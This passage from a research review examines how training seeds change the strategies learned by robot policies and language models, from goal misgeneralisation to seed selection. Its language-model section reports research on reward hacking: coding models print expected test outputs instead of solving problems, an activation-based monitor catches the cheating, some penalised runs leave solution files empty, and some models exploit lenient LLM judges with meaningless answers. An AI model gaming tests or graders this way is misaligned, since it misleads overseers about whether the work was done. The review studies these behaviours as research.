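$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

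where η is how plausible each reward function or device was before anyone saw the behaviour. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward under the new conditions is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is, on average, greater than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. A robot that pushes every block to the far edge, correcting its course when the block slips, is easier to explain as pursuing a goal. An arm that jams against the table is easier to explain as a device.

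Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, because heading right no longer always led to the coin.

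In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, which left open whether it was following colour or shape. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way. If the designer wanted the agent to look for lines, the agent had learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several training seeds.

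### A thousand agents in a maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the maze result with far more seeds. They first found a flaw in the original test. The program shrank each maze image from 512 to 64 pixels per side before the agent saw it, which made the line invisible about half the time and the gem invisible only about a fifth of the time. An agent might therefore have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line.

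They built a simpler version with a maze of 5 by 5 squares, no dead ends, and new images of both objects in pure colours. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. Altogether they trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. In the first experiment they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, long enough for all of them to finish learning, and then faced the same 1,000 new mazes.

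Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured capability and preference separately. They measured capability by the average number of steps an agent took to reach either object, which was about 4 for trained agents and 96 for an agent moving at random. They measured preference by the share of mazes in which the agent reached a particular object first. They treated 80% as a full preference because an agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time when the other object was invisible.

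These two measures distinguish an agent that reaches the "wrong" object in 4 steps from one that wanders into it after 96. The average number of steps can mislead in rare cases, because an agent that gets stuck in a minority of mazes has a high average even if it moves efficiently in the others.

When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents remained capable and strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study. Several had no preference. The researchers then tested the same 100 agents with a green line instead of the red one. Many now went to the line, while others still went to the gem, and most agents remained capable. Agents trained from different seeds had mostly behaved alike in the first test, but the second showed that they had not all learned the same thing.

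This happens because the network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either grid. Training favoured neither grid, so this is a small, clear case of underspecification. The table shows what is visible in each grid against a black background.

| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
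|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line, used in training | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |

An agent that relies on the green grid can't detect the red line, so it goes to the gem. If the choice is between a green line and a gem, it detects both. An agent that relies on the red grid can detect the red line but not the green one. The red and green lines probably gave such different results because the first mazes had textured backgrounds, whose colours were unevenly spread over the three grids. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds, the two results were much more alike.

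They also gave the new agents a choice between a red line and a green line. About as many agents preferred the red line as the green one, and many others had no strong preference, perhaps because they had learned to use both grids. If the choice of grid explains the gem result, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the gem to the red line. A regression supported this, but one preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the other. One agent that preferred the green line to the red one still preferred the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned to recognise the line's shape.

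Many agents may therefore have gone to the gem because it was the only object they could detect, so it would be misleading to say that most simply valued colour over shape. This still counts as goal misgeneralisation if the designer wanted them to find lines, because the definition concerns behaviour and not what the agent can see. But the remedy would be different. Training with lines of several colours would probably help an agent that can't see red, because it would have to learn to use the other grids.

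Some seeds gave results unlike any of the others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and tested them with 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement whenever it had to choose between two lines that were each visible in only one grid.

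The researchers measured each preference over 1,000 mazes, so chance in testing can't explain the unusual agents. But they looked for these agents after the fact, using several search methods on 22 measurements per agent, and with so many measurements, at least one agent is likely to stand out somehow. One case in 512 also gives only a rough estimate of how common a particular oddity is. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000, which affects how many seeds a developer would need to test to find such a policy.

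The maze experiment isolates the effect of the seed much better than the robot studies do, because it uses hundreds of runs, identical tests and a separate measure of capability. However, it bears little resemblance to a real task. Trained agents finished in about four steps, real objects are rarely pure red or green, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that the mazes may be too uniform for agents to learn anything that generalises meaningfully.

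### Separating strategy from other causes

An experiment could test whether strategy explains the differences between seeds. Researchers would train perhaps twenty pushing policies that differ only in their seed, keep those with nearly equal returns, and sort them by strategy using contact records from ordinary episodes. They should finish sorting before they test the policies under new conditions, so the test results can't influence the groups. Policies that mix strategies would need their own group.

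All the policies would then face the same changes from the same starting positions. At least one change should affect the strategies differently for a known physical reason, such as a block too low for the housing to touch. Another should have no obvious connection with the choice of contact, such as a delay in the camera image. If F is a policy's failure rate after a change and C is its strategy, the variation in failure rates splits into two parts:

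$$\operatorname{Var}(F) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid C]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(F \mid C)\big]$$

The first part comes from differences between the strategies' average failure rates, and the second comes from differences among policies that share a strategy. The following failure rates are invented.

| Policy | Strategy | Failures with 3 cm blocks | Failures with a delayed camera |
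|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fingertips | 6% | 10% |
| B | Fingertips | 8% | 40% |
| C | Fingertips | 10% | 25% |
| D | Housing | 98% | 20% |
| E | Housing | 100% | 40% |
| F | Housing | 96% | 30% |

Strategy accounts for more than 99% of the variation with the low blocks but about 5% with the delayed camera, where most of the variation is between policies that use the same part of the gripper. A developer who knew only a policy's strategy could predict failures with the low blocks but not with the delayed camera.

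Six policies would be too few for firm conclusions. There are 20 ways to label three of them "fingertips" and three "housing", and 2 of these separate the low failure rates perfectly from the high ones, so a perfect split would occur by chance 10% of the time. With five policies of each kind, it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Each policy also needs enough test episodes. If a policy fails a quarter of the time, 40 episodes give an estimate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which would make policies with the same strategy look more different than they are.

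Even a clear separation would leave some doubt about whether the strategy causes the failures, because researchers didn't assign the strategies. The chance events early in training that led a run to use the housing might also have made its policy worse at correcting errors. Researchers could check this by steering some runs towards each strategy, for example by starting episodes with the fingertips already beside the block. If policies that use the housing fail on low blocks whether or not they were steered to it, the strategy is very probably the cause.

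Such an experiment looks feasible. By Yin and colleagues' figures for peg insertion, training one policy and its camera version takes roughly 110 hours on a single graphics processor, although they used several types. Training twenty would take about 2,200 hours. Their 41 attempts on the real robot took about 25 minutes, so at the same rate, testing all twenty policies under one set of conditions would take a little over eight hours.

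## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning also differ by seed?

Language models trained with different seeds usually finish with similar test scores, but they can differ in behaviour that the scores don't measure, such as how much their decisions depend on the reasoning they write down. In some experiments, certain runs learned to cheat a grader or stopped answering, while others did neither.

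### A shared starting point

Most of the robot policies in the earlier examples began with random weights. A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection (pretraining) and often then learns from example answers (fine-tuning). Reinforcement learning starts from the resulting model, which can already solve some of the problems, and every seed normally starts from the same weights.

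In *WinDOM* (2026), researchers trained a model to locate items on a computer screen in three runs that began with identical weights. The seed still determined which 8,000 training prompts were drawn from a larger set, their order, and the random choices the model made while writing its answers. Many developers use LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In *DAGent* (2026), which trains models to do research online, the seed set the starting values of these added weights as well as the data order. Developers usually choose starting values that keep the added weights from affecting the model's output at first.

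A shared start could narrow the range of strategies, because training can only reinforce methods that the model tries. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, show how this works in GRPO, the group-based training method described earlier. Each correct answer in a group gets the same credit, $A^+$. If $n_S$ of the correct answers use method $S$, the total credit for that method is

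$$M(S) = n_S A^+$$

Suppose the model writes a group of 64 answers to a question, with a 60% chance of using method A in each answer and a 10% chance of using method B, and both methods always work. On average, A is rewarded about 38 times and B about 6 times, so B will almost never be rewarded more often than A, whatever the seed. If the chances are instead 30% for A and 28% for B, B is rewarded more often in about four groups out of ten, so chance could decide which method gets an early lead. Runs should therefore be more alike when the starting model uses one method much more often than any other.

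None of the studies in this section trained the same model from random weights for comparison, so they can't show how much starting from the same weights narrows the range of strategies. They also don't show whether language models vary more or less than robots, because the tasks are too different to compare. A robot's choice of contact, for example, has no obvious equivalent in a written answer.

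### Scores usually agree

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SD-Search*, trained a language model to answer questions with the help of a search engine. Averaged over seven tests and five seeds, its answers exactly matched the expected ones on 42.8% of questions, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.8 percentage points. The standard deviation was largest, at 2.6 points, on the smallest test, where it amounts to about three of 125 questions. Ma and colleagues call five seeds a modest sample, but with every seed their method beat the ordinary reinforcement learning method they retrained for comparison.

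Other studies found similar agreement between seeds. The best and worst of the three *WinDOM* runs differed by 0.9 points on one test and by less on two others. In *DAGent*, the standard deviation across three seeds was below 1.6 points on all three tests.

Training can even fail at the same moment with different seeds. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) studied models trained on answers that earlier versions of them wrote. At each of the higher learning rates, which make the model change faster, three runs with different seeds collapsed in the same batch of answers. At four lower rates, all three runs were stable and had nearly indistinguishable reward curves. The paper's explanation is that the part of the updates common to every seed outweighed the random part.

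Runs with different seeds can end with similar scores even if they progressed differently during training. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), two seeds finished with 47.0% and 50.3% on school mathematics problems. One run peaked at step 150 of 200 and then declined, while the other reached its best score at the last step, so the gap would have been different if both runs had been stopped earlier.

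### Why stable scores don't show stable behaviour

These tests record whether an answer is right, not how the model reached it. Two of the search models could answer the same number of questions correctly even if one made a single precise search and the other made three vague ones. Ma and colleagues compared only the models' scores across seeds, so their results don't show whether they searched in similar ways.

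A larger difference could also go unnoticed. Suppose two coding models each pass the tests for 80 of 100 problems. One writes 80 working programs, while the other writes 50 and passes the remaining 30 problems with programs that check for the test inputs and print the expected outputs. Both models earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the first model, even though the second model's 30 shortcuts would fail on new inputs.

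Behaviour can also vary when it doesn't affect the reward. In the rounding experiment described earlier, how often models solved their tasks varied much less than how often they disclosed their failures.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) measured another behaviour that a score can miss. Their model follows a conversation between several people and decides whether to speak. It writes out its reasoning first, but that reasoning is useful for checking the decision only if it influences the decision.

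To test this influence, Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway and asked the model to decide again. They also replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. In the original model, filler changed 40.3% of decisions and cutting the reasoning changed 27.7%. The difference of 12.6 percentage points (0.126) is the dependence gap. A positive gap means the first half of the reasoning preserves the decision better than filler does. The comparison with filler is necessary because any disruption to the format makes this model more likely to speak.

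They then trained six copies of the model, using three seeds for each of two rewards. One reward depended only on whether the decision was correct. The other added a bonus when the decision was correct and cutting the reasoning short would have changed it.

| Run | Dependence gap, accuracy reward | Dependence gap, accuracy reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.046 | +0.080 |
| 2 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
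| 3 | +0.110 | +0.063 |
| Mean | +0.029 | +0.084 |

With the accuracy reward, the gap changed sign between seeds. In the second run, half of the model's own reasoning preserved its decisions less well than filler did. The highest and lowest results under this reward differ by 0.180, while the means for the two rewards differ by only 0.056. Comparing only the second run of each kind would suggest that the bonus greatly increased dependence on the reasoning, while comparing only the third would suggest the opposite.

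Each of the six gaps was statistically significant on its own, but significance for one trained model doesn't show what another seed would produce. The same limit applies to testing one robot policy over many episodes. Mendi and Bent therefore treat the training run, rather than the test question, as the unit for comparing rewards.

Three runs per reward are too few to rule out a real effect of the bonus. The experiment also doesn't show that models with equal scores differed in their use of reasoning, because the paper reports each seed's dependence gap but not its decision score. The conversations were synthetic, so the size of the variation may be different on other tasks.

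### When an average hides opposite results

Scores themselves can vary a lot between seeds while their average barely changes. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a language-model system that plays Connect Four, in which players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. One version learned from the results of games. The other also received rewards for individual moves, based on another language model's judgements.

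With the first three seeds, the version without the extra rewards won 75 of 180 games and the version with them won 65. The entire difference came from one seed. The ten games that made the difference all followed the same sequence of moves, so they were not ten independent pieces of evidence. In those games, the losing system had an immediate win available but kept choosing a column that was already full. After three attempts, the program made a legal move for it, which missed the win.

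Luan and colleagues then trained both versions with seven more seeds. On average, the extra rewards lowered the win rate by only 0.24 percentage points, but the effect for individual seeds ranged from a loss of 17.22 points to a gain of 16.67. The effect was positive for two seeds, negative for two and zero for three.

This experiment is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it first appears. An audit of the training records showed that the systems had learned to imitate a teacher's moves, weighted according to the reward, rather than learning from moves they chose themselves. In a follow-up where they did learn from their own moves, the extra rewards changed the win rate by −10, −20 and 0 percentage points for three seeds, but each system played only 20 games per seed, so 10 points is two games. Luan and colleagues also compared wins, which don't show whether the systems used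 different styles of play.

### Reward hacking in some runs only

Reward hacking can also appear in some language-model runs but not others. Jiang, Li and colleagues (*HACKTRACE*, 2026) studied coding models that can pass a visible test by printing its expected answers instead of solving the problem. They also built a monitor that uses the model's internal calculations to estimate whether it is cheating, and they reduced the reward when it appeared to be.

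Without a penalty, an average of between 82% and 91% of the solutions that passed the visible test involved cheating, depending on the set-up. Strong penalties cut this average, also taken over seeds, to between 1% and 5%. With a weaker penalty, the average over 16 seeds was 30%, compared with 39% for another type of monitor, but the seeds varied so much that either could have the lower true average. These figures are a poor guide to how often cheating occurs in ordinary use, because the project's prompts encouraged it. The coding prompt told the model to pass the test "by any means necessary". Under a prompt without that encouragement, the model cheated in only about 1% of attempts.

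A penalty can also produce a different fault, in which models trained from some seeds usually leave the solution file empty. Jiang and colleagues trained ten seeds with a strong penalty and gave each model 60 new problems. After 120 training steps, two models left the file empty in at least 87% of attempts, while the other eight did so in at most 28%. By step 360, one of the two had recovered and left 27% empty, but the other still left 98% empty.

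With the other monitor, nine of ten runs had largely stopped writing solutions by step 360. That monitor penalised honest programs more heavily, so writing nothing may have become the safer choice. Since only one seed did not do this, the problem was mostly in the training method.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examines why one run finds a particular trick when another doesn't. In its experiments, a language model answered mathematics problems and a second language model judged the answers. Some judges accepted meaningless answers, such as a lone opening brace. The first model rarely produced such answers on its own, so the researchers fine-tuned it on data that included 14 kinds of them. They then trained it on hard problems with seven judges, using three seeds for each judge. Reward hacking occurred in 12 of the 21 runs. One judge was exploited with all three seeds,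 while the model it was built from, also used as a judge, was exploited with only one.

Here, the seed also determined how common each trick was in the fine-tuning data. The three seeds therefore started reinforcement learning from different models, and the results can't be put down to chance during reinforcement learning alone. They do support the idea that the starting model shapes what a run finds. Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the starting model used each trick by how often the judge accepted it:

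$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p$ is the share that use the trick, and $f$ is the probability that the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. One that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The model should therefore learn the first trick sooner, although the second fools the judge more often when used. In all 12 runs with reward hacking, the model first exploited the trick with the highest exposure.

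Exposure did not fully determine which trick a run ended with. In a smaller experiment, Lyu and colleagues included only two tricks in the fine-tuning data and ran the same recipe with two seeds and the same judge. Both runs first exploited the trick with the higher exposure. In one run, the model later switched to the second trick, which fooled the judge more often. In the other, the model had stopped producing the second trick, so it kept exploiting the first.

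*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that a few cheating demonstrations in the fine-tuning data were enough to start reward hacking in models that otherwise resisted it. When only some runs cheat, developers should therefore check that the runs started from the same model before attributing the difference to the seed.

### Most studies use very few seeds

Most of the language-model studies here use one to three seeds per method. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* uses one seed for its main results and two for its additional experiments. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) uses one for its main experiment and three for a check. Ma and colleagues use five, and Jiang and colleagues use up to 16 in some conditions.

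A single seed can exaggerate an improvement. Cao and colleagues changed GRPO to give more credit to rare correct methods. With the seed used in their main results, the change raised a combined measure of success over as many as 256 attempts per problem by 2.9 points. Two further seeds gave smaller gains of 1.9 and 0.6 points.

Small samples are a bigger problem for behaviour that appears in only some runs. If one run in five learns to cheat, a study with three seeds will include no cheating runs about half the time. Even when a study does include one, researchers will miss the cheating if they record only the score.

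## Should developers select a seed, make runs agree, or keep several strategies?

Developers can deal with differences between seeds by training several policies and choosing one, ruling out unwanted strategies before training, making separate runs behave alike, or training one policy to use several strategies. These methods can conflict. For example, choosing among runs is pointless if they all behave the same way.

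### Choosing one of several runs

Seed selection means training with several seeds, testing the resulting policies and using the best one. Yin and colleagues did this for peg insertion, using the noise test described earlier. Suppose 30% of runs produce a policy robust enough for the real robot. The chance that $n$ independent runs include at least one such policy is

$$1 - 0.7^n$$

If each run has a 30% chance of producing a robust policy, the chance that at least one does is 83% for five runs and 97% for ten. The developer then has to recognise the robust policy. If every robust policy and half of the fragile ones pass the stress test, and the developer picks at random among those that pass, the chance of choosing a robust policy after five runs is 46%. If the test results are unrelated to robustness, the chance stays at 30%, however many runs the developer trains.

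Those runs can take a lot of computing time. Based on Yin and colleagues' training times, one policy takes about 40 GPU-hours for peg insertion and 160 for screwing in a table leg, so five would take 200 to 800 GPU-hours, depending on the task. Only the chosen policy then needs a camera-based version.

If developers pick the policy with the highest test score, that score will on average overstate the policy's true success rate, because luck helps determine which policy scores highest. Suppose five policies each have a true success rate of 80%, and each attempts 20 episodes. The highest of the five scores will average 90%. With twenty such policies, it will average 95%, even though they are all equally good and choosing among them gains nothing. Testing the five policies for 200 episodes each lowers the average highest score to about 83%.

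Clary and colleagues warn that this kind of selection can also favour erratic policies over ones with a better average, since an erratic policy is more likely to score exceptionally well in a test. They suggest several corrections, including testing the winner again. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same problem in randomised experiments, calls the gap between the winner's observed score and its true average the "selective winner's curse". A fresh test with new evaluation seeds removes this bias. But if the developer rejects the winner because of that test and moves on to the runner-up, the test has become part of the selection, and the next winner needs another fresh test.

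Testing on new episodes in the same simulator doesn't correct for the simulator's errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that using separate data for selection and evaluation can fail to remove the bias when the evaluating model is wrong. A policy that exploits a simulator error can be selected and then pass a test on new episodes, so the final test has to include the real robot. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, cites an older hypothesis that the best solutions in simulation often rely on whatever the simulator models badly.

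The choice of test matters just as much. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) trained SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements, with four seeds on the same 200 demonstrations. The four policies differed by about 1% on the usual offline test, which measures how closely a policy's actions match demonstrations it didn't train on. On the real arm, they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* reports matching counts of starts, along with 1, 3, 4 and 7 successes. The policies were trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and ten attempts per policy is a small sample, but a developer who selected on the offline error would have had almost no information about which policy would start most often.

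Khor and Weng observe in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) that engineers mostly choose policies for real robots by trial and error. Even a single run offers many candidates. In one of their humanoid walking runs, the reward peaked at about the 3,000th update, dipped, and fluctuated within a narrow range until the 20,000th. They argue that neither randomised nor adversarial simulator tests reliably predict which candidate will do best on a particular real robot.

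They propose ranking policies by a worst-case score instead. Let $q(s)$ be how often a policy visits state $s$ in simulation, and let $\psi(s)$ be its reward there. A program looks for other visiting frequencies ρ that make the average reward as low as possible without moving too far from $q$:

$$\min_{\rho} \sum_s \psi(s)\,\rho(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s \frac{\rho(s)^2}{q(s)} - 1 \le k$$

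Suppose one policy earns 1 in 90% of its states and 0 in the rest, while another earns 0.88 everywhere. With $k = 0.09$, the first policy's worst-case score is 0.81, down from 0.90, and the second's stays at 0.88, so the second ranks higher. Khor and Weng report that the worst-case score predicted real walking performance better than ordinary simulated scores did. They also offer a proof that it ranks policies at least as well as the simulated score, but that can't always hold, because if the simulator in this example were exact, the first policy would be better and the worst-case score would still favor the second.

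The method also gives no weight to states that the policy never visited in simulation. If every simulated block was 6 cm tall, reweighting cannot show that a policy fails on 3 cm blocks.

When comparing training methods, it is sensible to test a middle-ranked seed, because the best seed would make any method look better than it usually is. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranked 30 seeds of each method in simulation, then tested the middle policy from each on a real robot arm, which had to reach 50 target points. But a developer who only needs a working robot has no reason to prefer the middle policy.

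### Ruling out a strategy before training

If a developer already knows which strategy is unacceptable, changing the training task may be more efficient than training many runs and discarding the bad ones. For example, a contact penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the return for every step on which the wrong part touches the object. Suppose a policy that pushes with the housing touches the object with it for 16 steps and has a return of −18, while a fingertip policy has a return of −20. A penalty of 0.1 per step lowers the housing policy's return to −19.6, which is still the higher of the two, but a penalty of 0.2 lowers it to −21.2, below the fingertip policy's.

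A reward can also depend on how a robot hand touches an object. In *Learning Controlled Separation of Small Objects Between Two Fingers* (2026), the hand must keep a chosen number of pellets between its fingertips. It receives reward only if every contact is on the front of the fingertip, which stops it from rolling pellets on top of the fingertips or clamping them at the sides. *LUCID* (2026) uses a softer rule. Some of its rewards stay near zero until the hand grips the object with its thumb opposing the fingers, and they rise to full value as the contact force increases from 1 to 2 newtons. Touching the object with the palm or the inner finger segments adds a small, capped bonus.

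Ending the episode is a stricter measure. *Learning Reactive Dexterous Grasping via Hierarchical Task-Space RL Planning* (2026) applies a termination penalty when the links of the arm hit the table. In the humanoid experiments of Cha and colleagues, an episode ended early if any part other than the feet made undesired contact. Termination can backfire in a task like pushing, where the reward is −1 for every unfinished step. A policy that touches the block with the housing on step 5 would end the episode with a return of −5, which is higher than the −20 it could earn by doing the task. The termination penalty therefore has to be larger than the step penalties the policy avoids by ending the episode early.

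Developers can also change the simulated robot's shape. Yin and colleagues put an enlarged, invisible collision shape around the wrist camera's mount to discourage movements that might knock the camera against something. They also narrowed the range of the simulated wrist joints, and report that these changes made the robot more reliable without harming performance. An enlarged shape could make the pushing gripper less reliable unless contact were also penalized, because the policy might learn to push the block with a surface that the real gripper doesn't have. Longer fingers on both the simulated and the real gripper would keep the housing clear of the block.

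Demonstrations can specify contacts that are hard to describe in a formula. *DexDuet* (2026) divides human and robot hands into the palm, the thumb and each of the other fingers, and rewards each part of the robot hand for touching the object where the matching part of the person's hand did. *PatternDex* (2026) gives the policy target wrist positions and points for the fingers to touch, and reports that this makes training much more efficient than specifying only the object's movement. In the earlier plate experiment, however, copying a person's fingertips slowed learning. The results may be compatible, because PatternDex uses two hands to handle jointed objects, and an agent is less likely to find the right contacts for that task by itself.

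Domain randomisation doesn't prohibit any contact, but it can make the unwanted one unprofitable. If training blocks vary evenly in height from 3 to 6 cm, a third of them are too low for a housing that passes 4 cm above the table. The housing policy then averages

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(-18) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-50) \approx -29$$

while the fingertip policy still averages about −20. Training now favours the fingertips without any reference to them in the reward. Varying the block's mass and colour instead would probably leave the housing policy ahead, so the developer still has to choose the right property to vary.

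Sometimes the simulator has no setting for the property that matters. Cha and colleagues tested their walking policies in a simulation with springy joints, which none of the training simulations had included. Two of the three policies trained with domain randomisation collapsed, and the third made no forward progress. In *PolySim* (2025), simulated humanoids learned to reproduce a recorded human movement. Policies trained with domain randomisation in a single simulator succeeded in 10% of attempts when moved to a different simulator, MuJoCo. Training in two simulators gave the same success rate, but adding a third raised the rate to 100%. These figures are for one movement, so they don't show that three simulators are generally enough.

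The main objection to these restrictions is that they can block good solutions along with bad ones. Yin and colleagues' robot pressed a table leg against the table to get a better grip before screwing it in, and a rule against touching the table with the leg would have prevented that. Zhou and Held's robot could grasp a wide box only by tilting it against a wall. But a rule that rewarded only firm grasps might have helped in the drawer task, because it would have ruled out the drawer-flipping strategy, which usually failed on the real robot.

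A severe penalty can also stop the agent from learning the task. In the constructed example, more than two thirds of the untrained gripper's first contacts are with the housing. If each of those contacts brings a large penalty, the agent may learn to stay away from the block before it discovers that fingertip contact is allowed. Something similar may have happened to the coding models that left their files empty under a strong penalty for cheating.

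### Making separate runs agree

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* tries to make policies from separate runs behave alike without saying what they should do. Its method is Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED). It builds on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random as well as for doing the task. A number called the temperature, α, sets how much randomness is worth. If $Q(s,a)$ is the return that the agent expects from action $a$ in state $s$, the ideal policy has the form

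$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

At a low temperature, the policy nearly always takes the action it rates highest, so two runs that rate the actions slightly differently can behave in opposite ways. Raising the temperature makes the two policies more alike because it moves both toward choosing evenly among all actions.

The paper proves how high the temperature has to be. Take two runs with estimates $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, a finite set of actions, and the same temperature in a given state. For any positive number κ,

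$$\alpha(s) \ge \frac{\max_a |Q_1(s,a) - Q_2(s,a)|}{\kappa} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_2) \le 2\kappa$$

If the values that two policies assign to each action in a state differ by at most κ times the temperature, the KL divergence between the policies in that state is at most 2κ. The factor of 2 arises because the divergence has two parts, each at most κ. One comes from the difference in the values of the chosen actions, and the other from the difference in the totals that make each policy's probabilities add up to 1.

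Suppose one run values two actions at 10 and 9, and another values them at 9 and 10, so the largest disagreement is 1. With α = 0.1, each run takes its higher-valued action more than 99.9% of the time, and the divergence is about 10. With α = 2, each run takes its higher-valued action only 62% of the time, and the divergence drops to 0.12. In this second case κ is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees a divergence of at most 1.

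A training run normally has no access to another run's estimates, so QED compares two critics, separate networks that estimate $Q$ within the same run. Many algorithms already have two critics. In each state, the program samples eight actions from the policy, measures how much the critics' estimates of each one differ, and raises the temperature in proportion to a value close to the largest difference. As the estimates move closer together, the temperature falls towards its usual level and the policy can commit to good actions.

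The paper reports a test of this substitute on 18 simulated control tasks. Early disagreement between the two critics explained 77% of the variation across tasks in how much separate runs disagreed. This is good evidence that critic disagreement identifies tasks where runs will differ, but it doesn't show that it identifies the states within a task where they will differ. The two critics also learn from the same experience, so they may agree where a run with different experience would disagree.

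The main experiment used the same 18 tasks, with ten seeds for every method and 2 million training steps per run. Adding QED to two existing algorithms reduced the divergence between runs by a factor of about 100 in both cases, and with a well-chosen setting the return did not fall. In the cheetah task, where ordinary training had produced three visibly different starts, all three policies trained with QED began with the same wide jump. The average actions of separate policies also moved closer together, so added randomness alone doesn't explain the lower divergence.

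QED's strongest settings reduced the return by about 5% with the MAD-SAC algorithm and by more than 10% with SAC-LN. QED also cut the variance in returns by up to half with MAD-SAC, but not with SAC-LN, because some of its runs became unstable. Learning took longer because the agent keeps exploring until its critics agree. The trade-off was worse for bodies with more joints, and the divergence often stayed above 1, which the paper describes as an important threshold for similar behaviour over many steps.

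Too much randomness can also mislead an agent. In a small demonstration in the paper, an agent had data about only some of the possible actions. With α = 0.1, it learned one of the good actions. With α = 0.15, it had to consider actions it had no data about, overestimated their value, and drifted away from the good ones. Both algorithms used with QED have features that limit this kind of error. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) argues more generally that rewarding randomness can lead to inferior policies in complex control tasks, particularly where precise actions matter. QED does better than a constant high temperature, which gave about 7% less return at the lowest divergence, but that doesn't show whether it would suit a delicate task such as inserting a peg.

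The most serious limitation for reliability is that runs can agree on a fragile strategy. If the starting pose makes contact with the housing much more likely, QED may lead every run to push with the housing, and all of them would then fail on 3 cm blocks. The experiments tested policies only on the tasks they had trained on, so they don't show whether consistent policies perform better under new conditions.

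Making runs agree also removes the variation that selection depends on. In the earlier example, five independent runs had an 83% chance of including a robust policy. If all five learned the same strategy, the chance would be no higher than for a single run. The developer would also lose a warning sign, because differences between seeds can reveal that the task allows several solutions.

### Keeping several strategies

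*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar et al., 2020) takes the opposite approach. Its method, structured maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (SMERL), trains one network to do the same task in several ways. Besides its usual observation, the network receives a number $z$, for example from 1 to 5, which stays the same for a whole episode, so each value of $z$ acts as a separate policy.

A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess $z$ from the states that the robot visits. The policy earns a bonus when the guess is easy, but only while its return is close to the best return that an ordinary agent achieved:

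$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = r + \alpha\, \mathbf{1}\big[J(\pi_z) \ge J^* - \varepsilon\big]\,\big(\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, α sets the weight of the bonus (not the temperature used earlier), $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct number, and $p(z)$ is the probability of guessing it blindly. With five numbers, a correct guess made with certainty is worth log 5, or about 1.6, and a blind guess is worth 0. The condition in square brackets keeps the policies inside the near-optimal set, so the agent can't earn the bonus by learning five distinct policies that do the task badly.

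When conditions change, the robot tries each policy for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return. If one policy pushed with the housing and another with the fingertips, the robot would fail once with a 3 cm block and then keep the policy that worked. Kumar and colleagues prove that this approach can work when the best policy after the change was already close to the best in training and still moves the same way. Their guarantee does not cover changes that require a movement that would have scored badly in training.

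They trained each method on a simulated cheetah, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper under one set of conditions, then tested it with an obstacle in the way, a force applied to a joint for a few steps, or some of the motors switched off for a time. With five strategies to try, SMERL was at least as robust as the ordinary algorithm on every robot and with every type of change. It also usually did better than five policies trained with the ordinary algorithm and no variety bonus, so the variety seems to have helped, not just the extra attempts. A simpler method that always paid the bonus did better than SMERL when the walker's motors failed. When the changes were large, every method failed on most tests. The experiments used only three training seeds per method, which is few for a study of reliability.

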